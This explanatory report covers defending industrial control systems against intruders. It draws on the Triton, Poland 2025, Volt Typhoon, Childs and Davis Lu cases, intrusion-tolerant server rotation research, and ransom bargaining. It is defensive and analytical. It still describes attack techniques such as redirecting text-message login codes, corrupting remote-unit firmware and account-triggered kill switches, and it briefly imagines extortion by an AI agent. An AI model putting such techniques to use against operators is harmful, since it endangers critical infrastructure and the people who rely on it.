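Accounts differ on how everyone missed the cause. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the later investigation, blamed Schneider in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019). He said the company checked the logs and the hardware, diagnosed a mechanical failure and did not investigate the rest of the plant. Schneider replied that it had not been on site, and that the refinery had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. Cutting the power had cleared their memory, so the laboratory could confirm only that the processors worked.

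E&E News, an energy publication that drew on unpublished documents and anonymous sources, reported that Schneider's specialists did run tests at the refinery. This supports Gutmanis on that point, but not on who was to blame. In both accounts, engineers tested the controller and found it sound while the intruders still had access to the workstation used to program it.

The intruders used the next two months to improve their malware. Alarms warned that controllers were in program mode, but operators dismissed the alarms because procedures required acknowledging them only once a day.

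At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six safety controllers tripped. E&E News reported that engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. Each controller has redundant processors that check one another, and their code no longer matched. The intruders probably did not mean to cause a shutdown. Schneider's Andrew Kling said in Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* that without the shutdown, the malware could have stayed on the system.

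American prosecutors later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal. No court has tested that allegation. Gutmanis said the worst result could have been a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

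This time the refinery called in a team from Saudi Aramco, its part-owner. The investigators could not at first rule out an insider, and they feared that the intruders had left programs that would cause damage once the intruders were disconnected. When staff changed passwords and began requiring a code sent by text message, the intruders changed the phone numbers in the company's contact lists to receive the codes themselves. A second login check gives little protection if the adversary can edit the records it relies on.

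Aramco's specialists could not count the infections or remove the intruders, so the refinery hired the American security firm FireEye. By 14 August the company had announced that the outage was over, and responders were then working in a running plant. "We knew that we couldn't rely on the integrity of the safety systems," Gutmanis said, as quoted by WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities.

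Idaho National Laboratory estimated the lost revenue at about $938,000. Petro Rabigh sold more than $9 billion of products a year, or about $1 million an hour, so the estimate equals less than an hour of normal sales. Either only a small part of the complex stopped or the estimate is much too low.

Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* describes charges that the intruder came back several weeks later, broke into a file server and looked for records of how the refinery had responded to the shutdown. CISA's advice to keep plans off compromised systems should therefore cover incident reports too. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* reports a 2022 FBI warning that the group was still active and that safety systems from any manufacturer were potential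 targets.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

The intruders who attacked Polish energy sites during snowstorms wanted to destroy equipment. They struck at least 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. At the farms, they got through firewalls that required only a password, and many of the devices behind the firewalls still had the manufacturer's default password.

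| Device at the farms | Its job | What the intruders did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi remote-control units | Let the grid operator monitor and control the substation | Loaded corrupted firmware, so the units restarted endlessly |
| Mikronika remote-control units | The same | Ran a command to delete every file |
| Hitachi protection relays, in two cases | Detect electrical faults and isolate them | Deleted essential files, so the relays shut down and could not restart |
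| Some operator-screen computers | Show staff the state of the substation | Overwrote the data |
| Moxa converters | Connect older equipment to the network | Reset them, changed the password and set an unreachable address |
| Firewalls | Guard the network and allow remote access | Reset them, which erased logs |

The farms kept generating electricity because the turbines and panels could run without the ruined remote-control units, but grid operators could no longer control the sites from a distance. A senior minister said at the time that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska found that the intruders could have disrupted generation at the farms, but that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid.

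Repair would still have been slow, because a unit that cannot finish starting up cannot accept new firmware over the network. Someone probably had to visit each substation, and these sites normally have no staff. Some of the Hitachi units could check the digital signature on new firmware and reject a forgery, but nobody had switched the feature on. A known flaw would have let the intruders bypass it anyway.

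The intruders at the large heat and power plant stole the directory's password database and, months later, used the directory to send a data-destroying program to the plant's computers. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the program on more than 100 machines.

The best account of a restoration comes from a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the attack to a wind farm. The intruders took over a cellular router there and used it to enter a private mobile network that the regional grid operator managed. Any device on the network could contact any other. The intruders found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password, and used it to explore the plant for a week.

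The attackers began at about 5:30 a.m. on 29 December. They switched Siemens controllers to "stop" and set passwords that kept staff from restarting them. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down.

At about 7:30, staff reset the controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat. But the intruders remained in the network until about 10:10, so they might have been able to stop the controllers again. The reset also wiped the controllers' logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them.

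Before leaving, the intruders corrupted the storage of the controller they had entered through. A factory reset did not repair the controller, and a forensic laboratory recovered nothing from it. Investigators could reconstruct the intruders' route partly because the wind farm's router ran old software that happened to keep its event log through a reset.

Contractors were working at the plant that week, and its managers assumed that one of them had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. Petro Rabigh had no such warning in June 2017, and it restarted with the intruders still inside. A trip with no confirmed cause is worth checking for intruders even when an innocent explanation is available, especially if other plants nearby have had trouble.

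CERT Polska linked the January findings to a group associated with Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos had attributed them with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). The repairs would have been the same whoever was responsible.

### Volt Typhoon at Littleton

Volt Typhoon caused no known damage at the Littleton utility. It entered through a firewall flaw that had been public for a year, according to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, which summarizes a magazine article about the case. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025) dates the entry to February 2023. CyberInsider reported that the utility had installed Dragos's monitoring equipment in August but had not finished connecting it to Dragos's threat hunters. The FBI's warning came about three months later.

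Dragos then sped up the work. Its analysts found the group using file-sharing and remote-desktop connections to move between machines close to the operational technology. In two sentences on the removal, Dragos (2025) reports that responders used the findings to remove the group, and that the utility changed its network architecture to take away any advantage the intruders had gained. The redesign was sensible because the group had been collecting information about the control systems, and a map of the old network would be less useful against a new one. Dragos does not say how many footholds the group had, or whether anyone replaced every password or checked the controllers' programs.

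It is also unclear how close the group came to the pumps and breakers. According to MITRE's summary, barriers between networks kept the group out of the OT. But Dragos lists office and control traffic sharing one network among the utility's earlier problems, so the barriers were probably weaker than the summary suggests.

Dragos was promoting its products, Schneider was defending its equipment, and American prosecutors were making a case. CERT Polska had less of a stake, but it relied on plant staff for information about the state of the controllers. The public cases are also a biased sample. Petro Rabigh and the small Polish plant drew attention because machines stopped. An operator who finds an altered controller and quietly replaces it has little reason to tell anyone, and some operators never find the alteration. These cases are therefore poor evidence of how often intruders alter controllers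 or how often careful replacement works.

### Replacing a controller in a running plant

Suppose responders suspect that intruders have compromised the controller that runs two pumps filling a town's water tank. Before replacing it, they should close the intruders' route to it and clean or replace the workstation that programs it. Otherwise the workstation may infect the new controller as soon as an engineer connects the two.

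Next, someone visits the site to check what the equipment is actually doing. They read the level at the tank, see which pumps are turning and measure the pressure with a portable gauge. If these readings differ from those on the screen, the crew uses the ones taken on site.

The water in the tank limits how long both pumps can stay off while a crew replaces the controller. If the tank holds 600 cubic metres of usable water and the town draws 100 an hour, the supply lasts six hours. A crew that needs two hours to replace the controller, and another two to reverse the change if it fails, should not start with less than 400 cubic metres. Most turbines have no comparable reserve, so replacing their controllers requires a standby controller or a planned stop.

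The crew then takes control away from the suspect device. At the pumps, they turn a switch from automatic to manual and start and stop the motors themselves. They have to test this beforehand, because on some equipment the switch only sends a signal that the controller can ignore. A standby controller may also be infected. Triton copied itself from one safety controller to others, and if a workstation is compromised, the controllers programmed from it are likely to be compromised too.

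An engineer copies whatever logs and memory can be read from the device before cutting the power. Petro Rabigh may have lost its evidence by unplugging the processors, and the Polish plant certainly lost some by resetting its controllers. The Polish staff made a reasonable choice, because people's heating was at stake. With a spare controller, they could have avoided that choice by installing the spare and keeping the old one for investigators.

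The engineer compares the program, settings and firmware with an offline copy, using a clean laptop because Stuxnet infected engineers' workstations and hid its changes to the controller code. A difference may be innocent, since staff often adjust a setting and forget to update the master copy, so somebody who knows the plant has to explain each change. A perfect match does not prove that the controller is clean, because Triton put part of its code in the device's working memory, outside the program that an engineer would normally compare.

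Some controllers accept a new program while running, but others have to stop first. Reloading is usually enough if only the program has changed. If the firmware may have changed too, replacing the device is safer, because corrupted firmware can survive a reload or falsely report that the reload succeeded.

The crew tests the new controller on a bench by feeding it simulated tank levels and checking that it starts a pump when the level is low and stops it when the level is high. They then connect it to the real sensors but not to the motors, and compare its commands with the actions of the person running the pumps. If they match for long enough, the controller takes over one pump, and later the other. Someone turns the controller's key switch out of program mode, locks the cabinet and stays at the tank for the first few cycles.

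People cannot stand in for a safety controller, because it may have to act faster than anyone can read a gauge. Responders should normally shut down the process before replacing a suspect safety controller, unless the plant has a separate safety system they trust. Staff should watch independent instruments throughout the shutdown, because the suspect controller may not work if something goes wrong.

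## Cleaning machines in rotation while the system runs

A crew can replace a pump's controller while the tank supplies the town, but a control centre's central servers must collect readings and issue commands day and night. Engineers can design the centre so that it never depends on any one server. Several servers do the same job and vote on every command, and a scheduler wipes each in turn and restarts it from a known-good copy. Researchers call this intrusion tolerance, because the service keeps working correctly while an intruder controls some of the machines.

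Rotation still cleans machines one at a time, but it makes them harder to retake. In the better designs, a restarted server comes back with new keys and a slightly different version of the software, and checks its data against the other servers' copies. The intruder has to break in again from scratch. The scheduler also restarts servers that nobody suspects, so it removes footholds that a search would have missed.

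### Why it takes six servers

Suppose a control centre has n servers and an intruder may control up to f of them. Besides crashing, a compromised server can send some servers an order to open a breaker and others an order to close it. Engineers call such arbitrary misbehaviour a Byzantine fault. To prevent contradictions, the system carries out a command only after q servers have approved it for a particular place in the sequence of commands.

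Up to k servers may be restarting at any time, and the f compromised ones may refuse to take part. The remaining servers must be able to reach q without them:

q ≤ n − f − k

Two conflicting commands must also never both collect q approvals. Any two groups of q servers have at least 2q − n members in common. If that overlap is larger than f, it includes at least one honest server, and an honest server approves only one command for each place in the sequence. So:

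2q − n ≥ f + 1

Putting the largest permitted q into this condition gives 2(n − f − k) − n ≥ f + 1, which simplifies to:

n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1

With exactly that many servers, q is 2f + k + 1.

| Servers the intruder may control (f) | Servers restarting at once (k) | Servers needed (n) | Servers that must agree (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 7 |

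Five servers would not be enough to tolerate one compromised server while another restarts (f = k = 1). If the compromised server refused to take part, only three would be left, so three approvals would have to be sufficient. But when all five were running, a compromised server E could approve "open" with A and B and "close" with C and D, so both conflicting commands would have enough approvals.

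If each restart takes ten minutes, a full rotation of six servers takes an hour. An intruder who controls one server cannot break the guarantee unless they take a second before losing the first at its next restart. A cautious estimate of the time they have is 70 minutes, a full rotation plus one restart, because a server is not clean until its restart has finished.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an intruder attacks all six servers at once and would need 30 days on average to break into any particular one. If nobody cleaned the servers, the intruder would hold two after about 11 days on average. If the operator restarted each server once a day, getting hold of two at once would take about two months, and with hourly restarts it would take about seven years. These figures assume that breaking into one server does not help with the next.

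### From a file server to a firewall

The method goes back to Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (2000). Earlier systems were guaranteed to work only if intruders took control of fewer than a third of the servers over the system's whole life. Castro and Liskov's system restarts every server regularly, so that limit has to hold only for a short window. They tested it on a shared file service and shortened the window to between two and ten minutes with little effect on response times.

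A compromised server must not be able to skip its turn to be cleaned, so Castro and Liskov relied on a hardware timer that regularly interrupts the server and hands control to a small program in read-only memory. A separate chip holds the server's private key and signs messages without revealing the key. An intruder would need physical access to tamper with these parts.

Later work found that an intruder could still delay a restart in some designs, for example by slowing the server's clock. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues therefore put the restart mechanism in a trusted component on each machine and linked these components through a separate network (*Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, 2010). They also gave the 3f + 2k + 1 formula for voting systems of this kind.

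They also added a way to clean a misbehaving server before its turn. If f + 1 servers report the same machine, the trusted component restarts it. At least one of those reports must come from an honest server, so an intruder cannot have healthy machines restarted at will.

Sousa and colleagues built a firewall for critical infrastructure to test this. It needed only four machines because the trusted components counted the votes. In 300 trials, no restart took longer than 146 seconds. A full rotation took 20 minutes, including gaps reserved for emergency restarts, which left an intruder at most 22.5 minutes to compromise a second machine. When one compromised machine flooded the protected network, legitimate traffic fell to about half its normal rate before the machine's scheduled restart. With early restarts switched on, traffic dropped by about a quarter for one second and then recovered.

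A server with a large database takes longer to clean than a firewall, which has little data to restore. In *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System* (2014), Platania, Obenshain and colleagues measured how long a restarted server needs to check and replace a corrupted database. In a group of seven servers, one terabyte took 8 hours 41 minutes, so cleaning all seven in turn would take about two and a half days. This pace may still be fast enough if the servers are hard to break into. In the team's model, restarting one server a day gives the system a 95% chance of running for 30 years without a failure, provided each server has at least a 54% chance of getting through a year uncompromised.

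### Spire under attack

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University used these ideas in Spire, a control system for power grids. Spire runs several copies of the central control server, and a compiler rearranges the program differently for each copy, so an attack that depends on the exact layout of one copy is very unlikely to work on another. Because many field controllers accept commands through insecure protocols, each one sits behind a small computer called a proxy, ideally connected by a single cable. The proxy exchanges encrypted messages with the control servers.

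Spire can also recover from some failures that an ordinary voting database could not. If too many servers crash and lose their data, the system can poll the field controllers to find which breakers are open and rebuild its record of the grid's state from those readings.

*Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019) describes two trials. In April 2017, at another American government laboratory, professional hackers from Sandia National Laboratories attacked Spire and a commercial control system set up according to NIST's recommended practices. The hackers started from the office network and reached the commercial system's control network within a few hours. There they copied a controller's memory and loaded altered settings that let them operate it.

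From the same starting point, the hackers could not see into Spire, and after a couple of hours they asked for a direct connection to its control network. Spire's developers were allowed only to watch. The hackers spent two days trying to impersonate machines, intercept messages and overload the network, without success. On the third day, the organisers gave them the source code and limited access to one of Spire's servers, and later full control of it. The hackers shut down that server's communications and tried to attack the other servers with altered software, but still could not disrupt the system.

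The comparison with the commercial system is mainly evidence for careful network configuration. Babay and colleagues write that without the proxy, separate networks and fixed address tables, the hackers would probably have at least blocked the service. The test is weaker evidence for voting, because the hackers never controlled more than one server. It did not test rotation, because Spire ran on four servers with automatic cleaning switched off.

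The second trial used six. In early 2018, the team installed Spire in a steam power plant in Hawaii that no longer generated power but still had control systems connected to the grid. Spire operated a real controller with three real breakers, plus 16 simulated controllers. It ran for six days without interruption or harm to the plant's other systems. On the last day, engineers repeatedly switched a breaker and found that Spire showed the change on screen faster than the plant's commercial control system.

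Nobody attacked Spire at the plant, and Babay and colleagues do not report how many restarts took place during the six days. The trial shows that the design is fast enough for real equipment. Neither trial combined a capable attacker with servers being cleaned in turn, the situation the formula is meant for.

A control centre can also lose its network connection, which makes even its clean servers unreachable. Babay, Tantillo and colleagues therefore spread Spire's servers over two control centres and two data centres spanning 250 miles, as described in *Network-Attack-Resilient Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (2018). This arrangement delivered nearly 99.999% of the system's updates. A later version for substations withstood another attack by Sandia's hackers in 2022, according to its developers.

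### How often to clean

Frequent restarts leave an intruder less time but use more computing power and give hardware and software more chances to fail. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this trade-off as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either player can move at any time to take control. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player learns who had control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time they hold the resource, minus a penalty proportional to how often they move.

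Cheap cleaning gives the operator a large advantage. Suppose breaking into a server costs an intruder $50,000, and controlling it is worth $10,000 an hour. If the operator cleans the server every four hours, even an intruder who gets back in immediately after each cleaning gains at most $40,000 per break-in. Every attack loses money, so the sensible choice is to stop. If cleaning cost the operator as much as breaking in costs the intruder, and both acted at regular intervals, neither would come out ahead.

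Virtual machines make frequent cleaning more practical. Platania and colleagues prepared a clean virtual machine in advance and switched to it in about eight seconds, although the new machine still had to check its data afterward.

Regular timing works well against an intruder who learns nothing during the game. But an intruder who can find out when the last cleaning happened can wait for the next one, break in again straight afterwards and hold the server most of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues showed that the defender can remove this advantage by choosing the intervals at random from an exponential distribution, because the time since the last cleaning then does not help predict the next. In their experiments, the defender did better still by adding a fixed minimum wait before each random interval.

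Random intervals are hard to combine with the voting design, which needs every server to be cleaned within a known time. A very long interval could give the intruder time to take over a second server. An operator could vary the timing but set a maximum interval, though each cleaning would then become somewhat easier to predict as its deadline approached.

FlipIt also assumes that cleaning always works and that control is worth the same every minute. The second assumption suits a spy reading messages better than a saboteur, who may need only a few seconds to open a breaker. The basic game has one resource, but an intruder facing six voting servers must control two at once. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources.

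### Cleaning on suspicion

Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, use security alerts to estimate the probability that each server is compromised, and restart a server when that probability passes a threshold. Unlike a fixed schedule, this method takes warning signs into account.

Suppose a server has a 1% chance of being compromised, and a burst of alerts is 50 times more likely on a compromised server than on a healthy one. One burst raises the probability to about 34%. A second, independent burst raises it to about 96%. With a threshold of 50%, the system would wait after the first burst and clean the server after the second.

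The threshold comes from minimising a cost:

J = ηT + F

The operator decides how much weight to give to cleaning compromised servers quickly, as opposed to cleaning less often. Hammar and Stadler proved that the best policy is to clean a server once the estimated probability that it is compromised reaches a threshold, provided that, among other conditions, serious alerts are more likely when a server is compromised. The system can set a maximum time between restarts. The threshold rises as that deadline approaches, because cleaning a server just before its scheduled restart achieves little. A second program adds servers when too few are healthy.

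They tested this on a cluster of 13 machines with ten kinds of intrusion, including guessed passwords and known software flaws. The table gives average results for runs that began with three servers.

| When the system cleans a server | Share of time within the tolerated number of failures | Average delay before cleaning | Share of one-minute steps with a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| On suspicion | 99% | 1.4 minutes | 9% |
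| Every 15 minutes | 97% | 6.1 minutes | 6.5% |
| Every 25 minutes | 93% | 8.6 minutes | 4% |
| Never | 8% | Not cleaned | 0% |

Most of the improvement came from cleaning the servers at all, whatever the trigger. Cleaning on suspicion cut the delay by more than three-quarters compared with the 15-minute schedule, but it used more restarts. In runs that began with nine servers, the 15-minute schedule stayed within the tolerated number of failures 99% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

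The results probably also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had calibrated the alert system on the same servers they used in the test. A real intruder may set off few alerts. Volt Typhoon, for instance, mostly logged in with valid passwords. Scheduled restarts are still necessary against such intruders.

An intruder could also cause false alerts to make the system keep restarting healthy servers. Limiting simultaneous restarts protects the service, but the system may then waste its restarts on the wrong machines. Hammar and Stadler acknowledged this weakness in their 2024 paper. In a 2025 revision, they treat the problem as a game against an opponent who adapts to the defence. They again report better availability and lower costs than existing methods in tests with ten types of intrusion.

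### Where rotation fails

The seven-year figure in the earlier example depends on the servers failing independently. If all six have the same flaw, an intruder who gets into one can take over another within minutes, long before the next restart. Spire's compiler guards against attacks that depend on a program's exact layout, but it does not correct a mistake in the voting rules. It also does not change the operating system, so Spire's developers moved every server to a stripped-down, up-to-date version of Linux. Using several operating systems would reduce the risk further, but staff would have to maintain all of them.

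Voting also does not protect against a harmful command that looks legitimate. If an intruder steals an operator's login and orders a breaker to open, six uncompromised servers will vote to open it. The command needs a separate check, such as a second person's approval or a safety limit built into the equipment.

The copy used for restarts is another shared weakness, because if it were infected, rotation would install it on every server within an hour. Platania and colleagues keep the copy on a read-only disc, which an intruder cannot alter remotely. But an administrator has to replace the disc to add security patches, and a bad patch would spread in the same way. It would be safer to try a new disc on one server for a few days before using it on the rest.

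An intruder who controls the restart mechanism could switch off all the servers at once, or stop cleaning the compromised ones. Platania and colleagues run the mechanism on a separate computer that controls the servers' power switches through an isolated network. Their virtual version restarts servers faster, but an intruder who takes over the software that manages the virtual machines may also reach the restart mechanism.

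The separate computer takes no messages from the voting servers, because Platania and colleagues considered such messages a possible route of attack. But a system that cleans servers on suspicion needs a channel of this kind to identify which one looks compromised, so an operator has to choose between faster cleaning and a more isolated restart mechanism. For a control centre with a good fixed schedule and few signs of attack, isolation is probably worth more than faster cleaning.

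Rotation may not be possible at the edge of the network, where a pump usually has only one controller. If an intruder has changed that controller's program, six clean servers cannot make it execute their commands. They also cannot detect false readings by voting, because all six receive the same readings. A proxy makes the controller harder to reach, but responders still have to replace a compromised controller on site.

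Older equipment raises the cost. An operator needs extra servers, separate networks and a proxy for each controller, and the control software must give the same result on every server. Spire's developers had to write new operator screens for both trials and rework parts of the system to run on the more secure version of Linux. The Hawaiian plant had several control systems for generation and transmission, and Spire ran only a small part of the transmission side. Babay, Schultz and colleagues had already warned in *Toward an Intrusion-Tolerant Power Grid* (2018) that methods developed for cloud computing do not necessarily transfer directly to power grids. A utility that is replacing its control centre anyway could include voting servers in the new design. A utility with ten years left on its existing equipment would probably do better to spend the money on isolation points and tested offline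 copies.

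## When removal would set off the damage

Cleaning servers in rotation works only if operators can restart them without harm. An adversary may have arranged for a restart, a lost connection or a closed account to set off damage, which makes the ordinary steps of a clean-up dangerous. Responders have to find the trigger, or make the damage bearable, before they remove the adversary's access.

### Commands, missed signals and conditions

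The simplest trigger is a command from an adversary who is still connected. With a missed-signal trigger, a program does its damage when an expected message fails to arrive, much as a train stops when the driver's foot comes off a safety pedal. Other programs wait for a condition, such as a date, a restart or the closing of a particular account.

| Trigger | What helps | What makes matters worse |
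|---|---|---|
| A command | Cutting all the adversary's connections at once | Blocking one route and leaving others open, which gives a warning |
| A missed signal | Keeping the signal going until responders have found and stopped the program | Disconnecting the network |
| A condition | Leaving the condition as it is until responders have found the program | Routine clean-up, such as disabling accounts or restarting machines |

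No emergency action is safe in every case. In NIST's example of a program that wipes the disk when its test messages fail, switching off the machine would be safer than unplugging its network cable, because a program that isn't running can't overwrite anything. But switching off a machine may erase settings that it holds only in temporary memory.

Responders who suspect a missed-signal trigger can sometimes let the regular message through and block all other traffic, or send the message themselves from a machine they control. The second option fails if the message changes each time in a way that only the adversary can predict.

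Defenders often have to act without knowing which trigger they face, if any. If they estimate a 20% chance that the intruder will send a destructive command in the next day, and a 2% chance that disconnection will set off equally bad damage, disconnecting is much safer. In most public cases of sabotage, including the 2015 blackout in Ukraine and the attacks in Poland, intruders started the damage themselves. Insiders can more easily set damage to follow their removal, because they can foresee which account their employer will close.

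### San Francisco, 2008

In July 2008 one employee held the only passwords to San Francisco's main computer network, and he had set up its core equipment so that a restart would erase the settings. The California Court of Appeal described these facts in *P. v. Childs* (2013), when it upheld his conviction.

Terry Childs was the city's principal network engineer. He had built the network, FiberWAN, which came to connect more than 65 departments to email, databases and the internet through five core routers at three sites. Other engineers could log in at first, but by the spring of 2007 only Childs could, and he refused to give his assistant the password. His manager, Herbert Tong, saw the danger but wanted the network finished and feared that a confrontation would slow Childs down. Tong also assumed that the equipment's password-recovery feature would let a new administrator in if necessary.

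Childs was blocking that route. Using the recovery feature means restarting the device, so he kept some settings only in memory that is erased when the power goes off. In December 2007 a power cut at the Human Services Agency wiped the agency's device, and its computers could not connect until he reloaded it. The agency's security officer objected. Childs proposed disabling password recovery instead, Tong agreed, and Childs soon disabled it on departmental devices across the city. He could not disable it on the core routers, so he erased their permanently stored settings. Tong had told him not to run equipment this way and did not know that all of FiberWAN now ran like this.

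After Childs had an angry confrontation with a new security manager in June, the city decided to reassign him. On 8 July he disabled the sockets that let an engineer plug directly into the core routers. The next morning he changed the password and set the routers to accept administrator logins from only one computer.

At a meeting that day, engineers listened over a speakerphone to test any password he gave. He gave false passwords and said no backup of the settings existed, but he had one on an encrypted disc in a city-owned laptop in his backpack. The managers took his keys, pager and phone, but he left with the laptop.

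Staff searched Childs's locked laboratory and found two padlocked filing cabinets with cables running through holes in the sides. The cables led to devices that could have let someone into the network from outside. Staff disconnected the devices from the network but left them running, and by 11 July had equipment monitoring for intrusions. Police arrested Childs the following night.

The network kept working, but nobody could repair it, change it or add departments. For the first week, engineers and consultants tried only methods that would not interrupt service. By 17 July they had concluded that these methods would not succeed soon, and they began to accept more risk. Building maintenance planned for 19 July would have cut the data centre's power and might have wiped the settings, so the city postponed it.

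On 21 July Childs, who was being held on $5 million bail, gave the mayor the passwords and backups through his lawyer. The first login attempt failed, and Childs had to supply more information before the engineers got in through one specific device. There had been no outage during the twelve days.

The city regained control without a shutdown because the engineers avoided triggering the loss of the settings until Childs cooperated. An intruder in another country would have felt much less pressure to cooperate. If Childs had kept refusing, rebuilding the settings would have cost an estimated $300,000 and might have disrupted the network for days. Replacing routers one at a time might have reduced the disruption, since the others had taken over the traffic when a fire cut power to two of them in March, but the city's main data centre had only one core router.

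Childs testified that he had been protecting the network from lax managers. The jury convicted him of denying computer services to an authorised user, and he received four years in prison. The court also ordered him to pay the city about $1.49 million. Only $380,000 of that was for the lockout itself, and the rest was for a new security system and for finding out whether he still had access.

The clean-up itself caused a failure, according to CIO's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case*. Prosecutors put passwords for the city's remote-access service into public court records. When the city changed them nearly two days later, it locked out everyone who used the service.

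### Davis Lu's account check

A company that suspends an employee normally disables their account immediately. Davis Lu, a software developer at the American company Eaton, had prepared for that.

Lu lost some of his responsibilities and access in a 2018 reorganisation. By 4 August 2019 he had planted code that crashed servers by endlessly starting new tasks, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. He also wrote a program that would lock out every user if his account in the company's directory was disabled. He named it IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". The company disabled his account on 9 September, and the program affected thousands of users around the world.

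The Justice Department says the company had put Lu on leave that day, but the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio says in *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* that the company had dismissed him. Both say his employment ended in October 2019, so leave is more likely.

PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* reported, citing a court filing, that engineers investigating the crashes traced the code to a server that only Lu could use, and that the lockout program was there too. The company lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and his lawyer said afterward that they would appeal. In August a judge sentenced him to four years.

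With hindsight, Eaton could have changed Lu's password, ended his open sessions and removed his privileges while leaving the account enabled. Lu could not have logged in, and his program would still have found the account enabled. This would not work against a program that watches for a changed password. The crashes were a more useful warning. When systems are failing for no known reason and one person has a server that nobody else can open, it makes sense to inspect that server before disabling the person's account.

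### Making the damage bearable first

The safest first step is to copy settings and data to offline storage that the adversary cannot reach, because reading a machine's settings is less likely to set off a trigger than changing them. San Francisco waited too long to do this, and by July 2008 only one person could log in to read the settings. The copies may also contain the trigger, so responders need to check them before restoring from them.

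Next, responders reduce what the threat can destroy. They can remove deletion rights from accounts that don't need them, but should leave a suspected insider's account until later. A water company can fill its towers and put staff beside the pumps, and a hospital can print its medication lists.

Looking for the trigger makes sense only after that. Likely places include scheduled tasks, programs that look up one named account, regular outgoing messages that nobody can explain, and equipment whose settings would be lost in a restart. Responders can also build an isolated copy of the system, then disable the account, cut the connection or move the clock forward and see what breaks. A test in which nothing breaks makes a trigger less likely but does not rule it out, because a program may detect that it is running in a copy or wait for two conditions together.

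Removing access comes last, at a time when demand is low and the people who would repair the damage are already on site.

Some invented figures show why preparation comes before the search. If there is a 10% chance of a trigger that would do $50 million of damage, the expected damage is $5 million. A search with an 80% chance of finding the trigger reduces the expected damage to $1 million. Copies and manual controls that limit the damage from a trigger to $5 million reduce the expected damage to $500,000 even if nobody searches, and they work against triggers that no search would find. Doing both reduces the expected damage to $100,000.

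If an intruder is already issuing commands, there is no time for all this. Responders may have to copy what they can in an hour, disconnect, and accept the smaller risk that a missed signal will set off the damage.

### Why anyone believes an extortionist

An extortionist has to reveal the threat, which turns the problem into a bargain. Suppose the victim will lose L if the extortionist carries out the threat. The chance of that is a if the victim refuses to pay and b if the victim pays. Looking only at its own losses, the victim gains by paying a ransom R when:

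R < (a − b)L

If the damage would cost $100 million (L), and the criminal is 90% likely to do it without payment (a) and 20% likely after payment (b), paying up to $70 million is worthwhile. If b is 80%, the limit drops to $10 million. If b is also 90%, the limit is zero, because paying doesn't make the damage less likely.

An extortionist therefore needs the victim to believe both the threat and the promise. He can support the threat by sending sample files to show that he has the data, and publishing it takes almost no effort. An automatic trigger could make a threat even more believable, because nobody has to decide later to carry it out. But the trigger might go off by accident and destroy whatever the victim was going to pay for.

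Some threats are bluffs. The ransomware group LockBit said it would publish data from Fulton County, Georgia, unless it received a ransom by 29 February 2024. The county said it did not pay, and when the deadline came, LockBit removed the county from its website without publishing the data. Experts told Krebs on Security (2024) that the group had probably lost the data in an FBI raid nine days earlier.

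The attacker's incentive to keep the promise is its reputation. LockBit argued in its ransom notes that if it cheated, "nobody will pay us in the future". That argument is good when victims can tell whether a gang has cheated. They can test a decryption tool on a few copied files before paying, and they soon learn whether it works on the rest. San Francisco's engineers could check a password in seconds. But nobody can check that a criminal has deleted every copy of a file. LockBit took more than $120 million from over 2,000 victims, and an official at Britain's National Crime Agency said the gang never deleted the data of those who paid.

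The victim can partly check a promise to disarm a trigger by asking where the program is and inspecting it, but finding one program does not rule out a second.

Reputation also matters only to a group that expects to stay in business, so it is a doubtful basis for bargaining with an AI agent and, as Change Healthcare found, with some criminals.

### Change Healthcare, 2024

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American pharmacies, doctors and insurers. On 12 February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. Nine days later they released ransomware. Without knowing how they had got in, Change's owner, UnitedHealth Group, cut all connections to Change's data centres. Andrew Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, said cutting the connections was extremely disruptive but kept the ransomware from spreading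 beyond Change (Witty (2024), in *Testimony of Andrew Witty*).

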